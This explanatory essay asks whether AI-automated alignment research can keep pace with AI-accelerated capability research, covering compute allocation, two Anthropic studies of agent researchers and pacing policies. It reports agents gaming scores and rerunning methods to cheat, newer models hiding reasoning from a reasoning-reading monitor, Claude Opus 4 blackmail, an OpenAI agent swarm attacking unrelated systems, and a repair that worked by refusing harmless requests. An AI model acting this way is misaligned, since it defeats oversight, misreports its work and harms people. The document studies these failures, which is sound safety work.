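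Carlsmith gives two reasons why commercial pressure might not produce good methods for judging hard-to-measure work in time for alignment research. A company may automate AI research first and leave fields like biology for later, so the methods arrive when little time remains. It could also avoid needing them by training AI on tasks with clear scores until its general ability carries over to everything else. The AI that finally does good alignment research would then be much more powerful and more likely to be scheming.

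### Assigning more AI labour to safety

Safety research will not necessarily get the same share of AI labour that it has today. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Because safety gets so little, a modest transfer makes a big difference. Suppose the company moves 15 percentage points from capabilities to safety, and that doubling the effort produces about 1.5 times as much progress (λ = 0.6). Safety research then has four times the compute and goes

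4^0.6 ≈ 2.3 times as fast

Capability research keeps 70% of its compute and runs at 0.7^0.6, or about 81%, of its old speed. Safety research speeds up by a factor of about 2.8 relative to capability research, which makes up for much of the disadvantage in the 60-day example.

The company could also take the compute for safety research from its customers. In the paper's model, this is the better choice if customers will use more than a certain share of the compute once the period of rapid progress is over. Below that share, some of the compute should come from capability research as well. Doing safety research early helps because the knowledge reduces every later danger, but the company has less compute and weaker AI researchers then.

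A more drastic option is to stop advancing capabilities for a while and have all the AI researchers work on alignment. According to a rough estimate from 2023, each month of a company's lead over its rivals would then give it as much alignment work as 15,000 people could do in 15 months. The estimate assumes that the chips used to train a model could run it at about 20 million tokens a second, and that 100 tokens are worth one second of a human researcher's time. The figure of 100 tokens was more or less made up, and the company would lose its lead at once if someone stole the model.

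Even this much labour might not be enough if the work is mostly serial. In the estimate, each AI does 15 months of work in a month, so finishing the toy model's 25-year pieces would require a 20-month lead. If people have to check the results, the gain would be smaller still.

Whether alignment keeps up also depends on how much research it takes to make each new generation safe. Ignoring duplicated work, a company that gives safety 5% of its compute and capabilities 50% will keep up only if making a generation safe takes no more than a tenth of the work of making it more capable. If the company shifts to 20% and 35%, alignment could take up to 57% as much work and still keep up. Nobody knows the true ratio of alignment work to capability work, and it could change from one generation to the next.

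The amounts of capability and alignment work probably rise and fall together. If small experiments turn out to be a poor guide to large models, AI labour will achieve less in both fields, and slower progress in capabilities will leave more time for alignment. In the worst case, intelligence has some simple core that AI could discover mostly by thinking. Capabilities could then leap ahead after very little research, and alignment researchers would have few models of intermediate strength to learn from.

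## What have AI systems achieved so far as alignment researchers?

AI agents working alone have found better fixes for some alignment problems than experienced researchers proposed, when software could score the results. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 Anthropic studies. In both, people chose the problem and built the scoring system, while the agents came up with methods, wrote the code, ran the training and decided what to try next.

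### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

If AI becomes more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong AI model on labels from a weaker one, some of which are wrong. The strong model is capable enough to outperform the weaker one, but it can also learn the weaker model's mistakes from the labels.

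In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

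Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the student reaches 75% after training on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between those two scores, a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

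Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 for chips and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The two results are not quite comparable. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If they worked eight-hour days, the two researchers spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods partly to the test. The agents finished only two days sooner, so their main advantage was the quality of the result.

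Many of the agents' methods are easy to understand. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples with the teacher's most confident labels, and then more gently on all of them. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, compared the teacher's labels with the strong model's predictions before training, estimated when the teacher was reliable, and trained the student on corrected labels. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail. They also found that understanding and checking a solution took far less time than inventing one would have, which matters if human judgement limits the pace of alignment research.

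People still helped steer the search by starting each agent with a different, loosely described research direction. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. More detailed instructions did not help, and agents with a fixed workflow did worse than those that planned their own work.

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to new tasks, judging maths solutions and judging code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method worked on both tasks, but the other worked only on maths because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

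The hardest test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The researchers tried a method that had earlier reached a PGR of 0.78, and it improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they asked for the model's opinions in a poor way, since they only had it choose between A and B without reasoning first. The other methods might still work, but this was the study's only test at the scale where a company would need them.

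### Repairing ten known failures

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered more kinds of problem. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten well-known failures in small open models (about 2 to 7 billion parameters). The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to help with something harmful) and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in material the model is processing).

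Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the scores so far and a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before it had results. Another AI model checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The rules forbade agents from using a stronger model to write the training examples, so any gain had to come from the method.

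The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved, which Chen and colleagues call the safety headroom closed:

headroom closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model starts at 50% on a test and reaches 80%, it has closed 60% of the headroom. Each failure had three to five tests, which the researchers combined with a geometric mean so a method had to improve all of them. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three tests has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one test gets an overall score of zero.

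The table shows the best method for each failure. The researchers later tried the agents' method on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the small one.

| Failure | Methods tried | Headroom closed | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 2 times |
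| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 2 times |

A model can look safer by becoming less useful, so the researchers also tested general knowledge, school maths and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, this check can miss a drop of about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The reward-hacking repair, which has the highest score in the table, also lowered maths performance by 10 points. Each drop could be chance, but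 a drop in all ten cases suggests that the repairs made the models somewhat less useful.

For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The researchers also used the agents' methods to train larger models. For example, the deception repair was developed on a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and it also worked on the version with 9 billion. Even the larger model is far smaller than a frontier model.

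The third test was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. An AI judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. The agents' methods did better than the original models in almost every comparison. This is the cleanest of the three tests because nobody used it to choose the methods.

The audit also shows how much a benchmark score can exaggerate a repair. The best deception method closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks, but in three-turn audits it lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect 1. The prompt-injection repair did much better, lowering the rating from 8.7 to 2.1. A deception method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the best method. Much of the later search may therefore have improved only the benchmark scores. Chen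 and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two failures and leave this question open.

### Did the agents beat people?

For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours to work on each idea. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

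According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception over several runs, while the human ideas closed an average of 20%. But each agent result is the best of about 160 attempts, and the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not improve them. The agents' best deception method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

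The difference in cost is clearer. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding chips, which is less than the $1,200 paid to a researcher for eight hours of work on one idea.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 agent runs that began with a researcher's proposal with 30 that did not, and found similar results. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different human ideas. This widened the search at first, but the agents converged again within about 20 methods. In the sycophancy run, 98% of the methods used the same published technique.

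### How many iterations a day?

A typical run tried about 160 methods in at most 48 hours, or at least 80 a day. That is at least 16 a day for each of the five agents, or one every 90 minutes. Training took about 30 of those minutes, so if the agents did everything else instantly, each could try at most 48 methods a day, three times as many.

A team of five agents testing 80 repairs a day could try about 5,600 in the 2.3 months that have recently separated Anthropic's best models. But these rounds can't replace new model generations. They all test repairs for a known failure in a model that never becomes more capable, so they can't reveal what new failures will appear in a stronger one.

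Later rounds also bring less improvement. Across the ten runs, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Progress slowed similarly when Chen and colleagues gave agents a week to repair ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in two larger open models. On the larger of the two, the agents found their best method with 80 hours left, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it.

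The week-long runs were also much slower. The table compares them with a typical run on a small model and a test on one of Anthropic's own models.

| Model under repair | Agents | Training chips | Methods | Time | Methods per day | Per chip per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 billion parameters | 5 | 5 | about 160 | up to 48 hours | about 80 | about 16 |
| 32 billion parameters | 12 | 96 | 340 | 7 days | 49 | 0.5 |
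| 72 billion parameters | 12 | 96 | 227 | 7 days | 32 | 0.3 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | not stated | not stated | over 50 | about 60 hours | about 20 | – |

With the larger models, each chip tested about 30 to 50 times fewer methods a day. This was partly because of model size and partly because every submission in the week-long runs also went through an audit of 548 conversations. Both causes would be present at a frontier company, where the models are larger still and the tests have to cover more.

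The experiment on an early version of Opus 4.8 comes closest to one model generation aligning the next. That version had received some initial training with alignment data but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, acted as the researcher and could create training data but not change the training method. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

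This is a strong result for 60 hours of work, but it makes the agent's work look closer to matching Anthropic's full training than it probably was. Sonnet 5 worked directly on improving the audit score, while Anthropic's training also had to address problems that the audit didn't measure. The two models were also very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap that Anthropic's models have recently covered in roughly a month. A model might have much more trouble aligning a successor several months ahead of it.

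### Problems that need a good score

Both studies cover only problems whose solutions can be scored, not the hard-to-supervise work that most worries critics of automated alignment research. Even for simpler problems, someone has to notice a failure and build a test for it before agents can start work on it. For example, agents could not have fixed Claude Opus 4's tendency to blackmail people until Anthropic had built scenarios that exposed it. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no test because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to need one.

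Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If checking a repair takes three days, an agent can finish at most one round in that time, compared with 48 rounds of the small-model loop. Chen and colleagues suspect that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, but they did not measure this.

A badly designed score can also reward the wrong thing. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points, while the best acceptable one got 22. The highest scorer had become safer partly by refusing harmless requests, and the researchers rejected it because they had foreseen this problem and added a check for it. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to replace inventing and trying out methods as the main limit on alignment research.

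Agents in both studies sometimes gamed the score. In the weak-to-strong study, some found ways to score well without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. In the August study, Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of those attempts, the agent just reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance, much as agents did in Epoch AI's InnovationEval. None of the methods the researchers reported came from an attempt they had identified as cheating.

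The 2.4% includes only the cheating that an AI monitor caught, partly by reading the agents' reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The same monitor would therefore probably miss more cheating by newer agents.

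### Do the repairs work elsewhere?

The results depend heavily on how many different tests the agents have to improve on. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection test, its best method closed 71% of the headroom. On two other prompt-injection tests, the same method closed −12% and 2%, making the model worse on one and barely changing it on the other. A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Three teams each improved the score on a different test, but on average their best methods did almost nothing on tests the teams hadn't seen.

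People run into the same problem. In their work on blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on near-copies of the tests and training on advice about ethical dilemmas improved test scores about equally, but only the advice also improved results in a broader audit. An agent that saw only the original test score would have had no reason to choose the advice dataset.

Some training carries over surprisingly well to behavior it did not directly target. Anthropic also trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly easy test because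 the later training also aimed to make the model harmless. Chen and colleagues have not tested whether their agents' repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a frontier model would normally go through.

A repair might also work differently in the next model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. If a company changes the early stages of training between generations, it may have to test old repairs again.

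In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, the company behind both studies of automated researchers, and wrote this after both had come out. The August repairs did pass tests that the agents hadn't seen, but most of those tests measured the same kind of failure as the original ones. The unseen test for power seeking used different games from the same benchmark as the original test.

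### Has anyone compared the two speed-ups?

No published study seems to measure how much AI speeds up alignment research and capability research under the same conditions. Neither of the Anthropic studies included a capability task, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed covers only capabilities.

The agents succeeded in these studies but failed to match a published human technique in InnovationEval. This does not show that alignment research is easier to automate, because the human standards were very different. In the alignment studies, the agents were compared only with a week of tuning older methods and with ideas that their inventors never got to test.

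A fair comparison would give the same agents the same time and chips for an alignment problem and a capability problem of similar difficulty, and have people attempt both as well. Researchers could do part of this by repeating METR's pilot, which compared people using an older and a newer Claude model on the same engineering task. They could add an alignment task and compare the gains on the two tasks. The result would still apply only to alignment problems with a clear score, where AI probably helps most.

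## What could keep the number of cycles from shrinking?

Nobody has shown that AI speeds up alignment research as much as capability research, so some researchers and company leaders want to slow capabilities down. In the example of a danger three years away and a new model every four months, a tenfold speed-up leaves about one generation in 3.6 months. Limiting the speed-up to twofold leaves 4.5 generations over 18 months. It would also delay the other benefits of those three years of progress, such as new medical treatments, by about 14 months.

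Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If a new model came out every four months, that would allow three to six more generations. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

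Releasing models less often would instead reduce the number of generations. At twice the earlier pace of research, a new model every six months instead of every four would leave three generations in those 18 months, not 4.5. To get more generations, a company has to slow the research or make each generation a smaller step.

### Making new models wait

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones is an attempt to slow the feedback loop itself. Amodei said the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

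To see how much the length of the wait matters, suppose each new model makes software twice as good, software improves in no other way, and everything else in the cycle takes no time. Software then can't double faster than once per wait. It currently doubles about every 137 days (4.5 months). The last two columns assume that software accounts for half of overall progress and that the supply of chips keeps growing as before.

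| Wait | Fastest software progress, relative to today | Fastest overall progress | Time to make three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9.8 times | 5.4 times | 7 months |
| 60 days | 2.3 times | 1.6 times | 22 months |
| 90 days | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 29 months |

On these assumptions, the proposed legal wait would keep progress below twice today's pace, while the 14-day wait would restrain only an extreme explosion. Both would be less effective in practice, because the previous model can go on doing research during the wait, and better scaffolds and tools can speed up that research without a new model. A wait also gives companies a reason to put more into each model. If every generation made software four times as good instead of twice as good, software could improve twice as fast under the same rule. A wait would therefore work better with a limit on the size of each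 step, such as the one Pachocki proposed.

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). At twice the earlier pace, though, researchers make 12 weeks' worth of progress in those six weeks, and the January run can use their findings. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This protects the public from misuse, but it does little to slow research if staff can still use the models internally.

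### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Companies can also decide in advance what pace of progress would call for more caution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated AI research that the company could cross in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or there could be "dramatic acceleration", with capabilities advancing at twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to the research. For the acceleration to count, automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must point towards still faster progress.

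In the policy's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so effective compute rises ninefold a year, or 81-fold at double the pace. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold to exclude a case that people inside the company had been discussing, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so progress stays steady. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the threshold has been hard to put into measurable terms.

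In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's assessment shows that Anthropic has already met it. METR's central estimate is just below a doubling, but its range extends well above a doubling, so the published numbers fit either view.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to closer scrutiny but not to a slower pace. The company plans ambitious security research projects and systematic alignment assessments. It also wants to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. If Anthropic removes important information from a public risk report on models past the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days.

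The policy requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have such a model can already make that argument, it must match their precautions. Neither situation seems likely while several companies are close to the frontier and disclose little about their safety measures. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

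Under an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have stopped training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change by pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments, which means the old pledge was weaker than it looked.

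The schedule for assessing risk has changed too. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had risen fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven months. At ten times that pace, it would take 22 days. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and does an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If generations lasted 12 days, two successors could arrive before that analysis was due.

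### OpenAI's pause, and where the chips went

OpenAI slowed some of its work in the summer of 2026 after a swarm of its AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its training ran, then restored it with many restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

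On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities, and the company moved work on it into more secure environments. Over the following week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up for about 85% of the fall.

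These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the work that OpenAI analysed. If that work used 100 chips in all, the change looks like this:

| | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

A rule that cut work on the most advanced model by more than half reduced total chip use by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that chips remain valuable when new controls arrive, and that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with the freed chips.

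The effect on progress is less certain, because the data cover one week and chips are only an input. If researchers learn nearly as much from experiments on weaker models as from experiments on Astra, the restriction hardly slowed research. If near-frontier experiments are irreplaceable, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, it slowed research by much more than 2%. OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that research did slow, at least for a while. By October, Epoch AI's researchers were already testing GPT-6 Astra.

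### Reserving people and chips for safety

The freed chips would help alignment if companies had to use them for safety research. OpenAI did something close to this by giving safety and alignment work priority when it moved paused Astra work into the new environments. Monitoring also takes computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its new system for watching models uses about 20% as much as the runs it watches. Monitoring helps OpenAI catch misbehaviour, but it is not research into why models misbehave.

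Constantin reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety. Extra people may help safety research more than extra chips would, because the scoring exercise in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rated it as much more limited by labour, and agents can't yet supply all the judgement it needs. Taking these people off other projects may also slow capabilities a little.

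A promise of computing power for alignment research is more useful if the amount grows with the company's total. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team ten months later, but the promise covered only a fixed amount anyway. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock is less than 1% of its 2026 stock. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its plans for alignment and security, but calls them goals rather than hard commitments.

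### Measuring whether safety keeps pace

To choose the right share, a company needs to know how much AI speeds up each kind of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, GovAI, March 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics for tracking automation and its effects, and recommends that companies compare progress in automating safety research with progress in automating capability research. The easiest ways to make this comparison are to test AI on tasks from both fields and to ask staff in both how much it helps them. Randomised trials would be more convincing but take far more effort.

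As a made-up example, suppose such a comparison showed that AI speeds up capability research twice as much as safety research. If doubling the effort produces about 1.5 times as much progress (λ = 0.6), safety research would need 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2 times, as much effort to catch up. A company that uses 5% of its computing power for safety research would have to raise that share to about 16%.

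Staff surveys are a weak basis for such a decision because METR found that people judge their own gains from AI poorly. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric is reliable and recommend reading several together. For example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check results, or widen it by producing more work than they can check. Useful measures include how researchers spend their time, which decisions companies leave to AI, what permissions agents have, and how often agents try to subvert the research. Because some of this information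 is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry.

OpenAI's September figures show that by mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures are a start, but they cover the research organisation as a whole, so they can't show whether its safety teams gained less than the others. OpenAI supports a legal duty for companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

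### A legal limit on the pace

A law could bind every US company at once, which would remove part of the competition problem. On 19 November, three members of the US House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose fines for violations, and create emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The discussion draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to the news site Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet*. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

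Eighteen months is long enough that, at twice the earlier pace, all 4.5 remaining generations in the worked example would pass before any limit on speed applied.

A regulator would also have to measure what it limits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework in June because there is no agreed way to test for recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Under the proposal, the US government's AI testing centre would work this out later with the companies it would be measuring. The institute points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident four years later. A limit based on benchmark scores would have another weakness, because companies choose which internal models to test.

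For verification, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such evaluators can find a lot, even if they can't publish most of it. They would have to track how a company uses its chips as well as its models, or the company could obey a limit on one model and speed up work on the others.

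Another approach is to require companies to argue that each new model is safe, and to stop development until outside auditors accept the argument. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only at the edge. He doubts that anyone yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under strong pressure to approve, and companies could end up carrying on as before with official approval. A limit on pace does not need such proof, but it also restricts models that would have been harmless.

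These proposals differ so much that Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what "pacing" means in practice. He warns that policymakers may rush to adopt a flawed version if researchers don't work out a better one first. He also thinks it would be a blunder to stop AI progress completely and resume it later from a worse position.

### Competition between countries

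A US law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason, saying that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Another reason is that he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wants the US to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, but has given few specifics. Training runs are easier to hide from inspectors than missiles are, and better algorithms need no new equipment that an inspector could see.

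Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from American work. If Chinese companies can advance mostly by themselves, a US slowdown would shrink the American lead and give alignment researchers less time than expected.

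Companies that call for a slowdown also have something to gain from it. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) says a company with billions of dollars in revenue would find it convenient if its competitors stopped developing new models. But support extends beyond one company. According to Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories asked for tools, not an immediate slowdown, so they may disagree on how much progress to give up.
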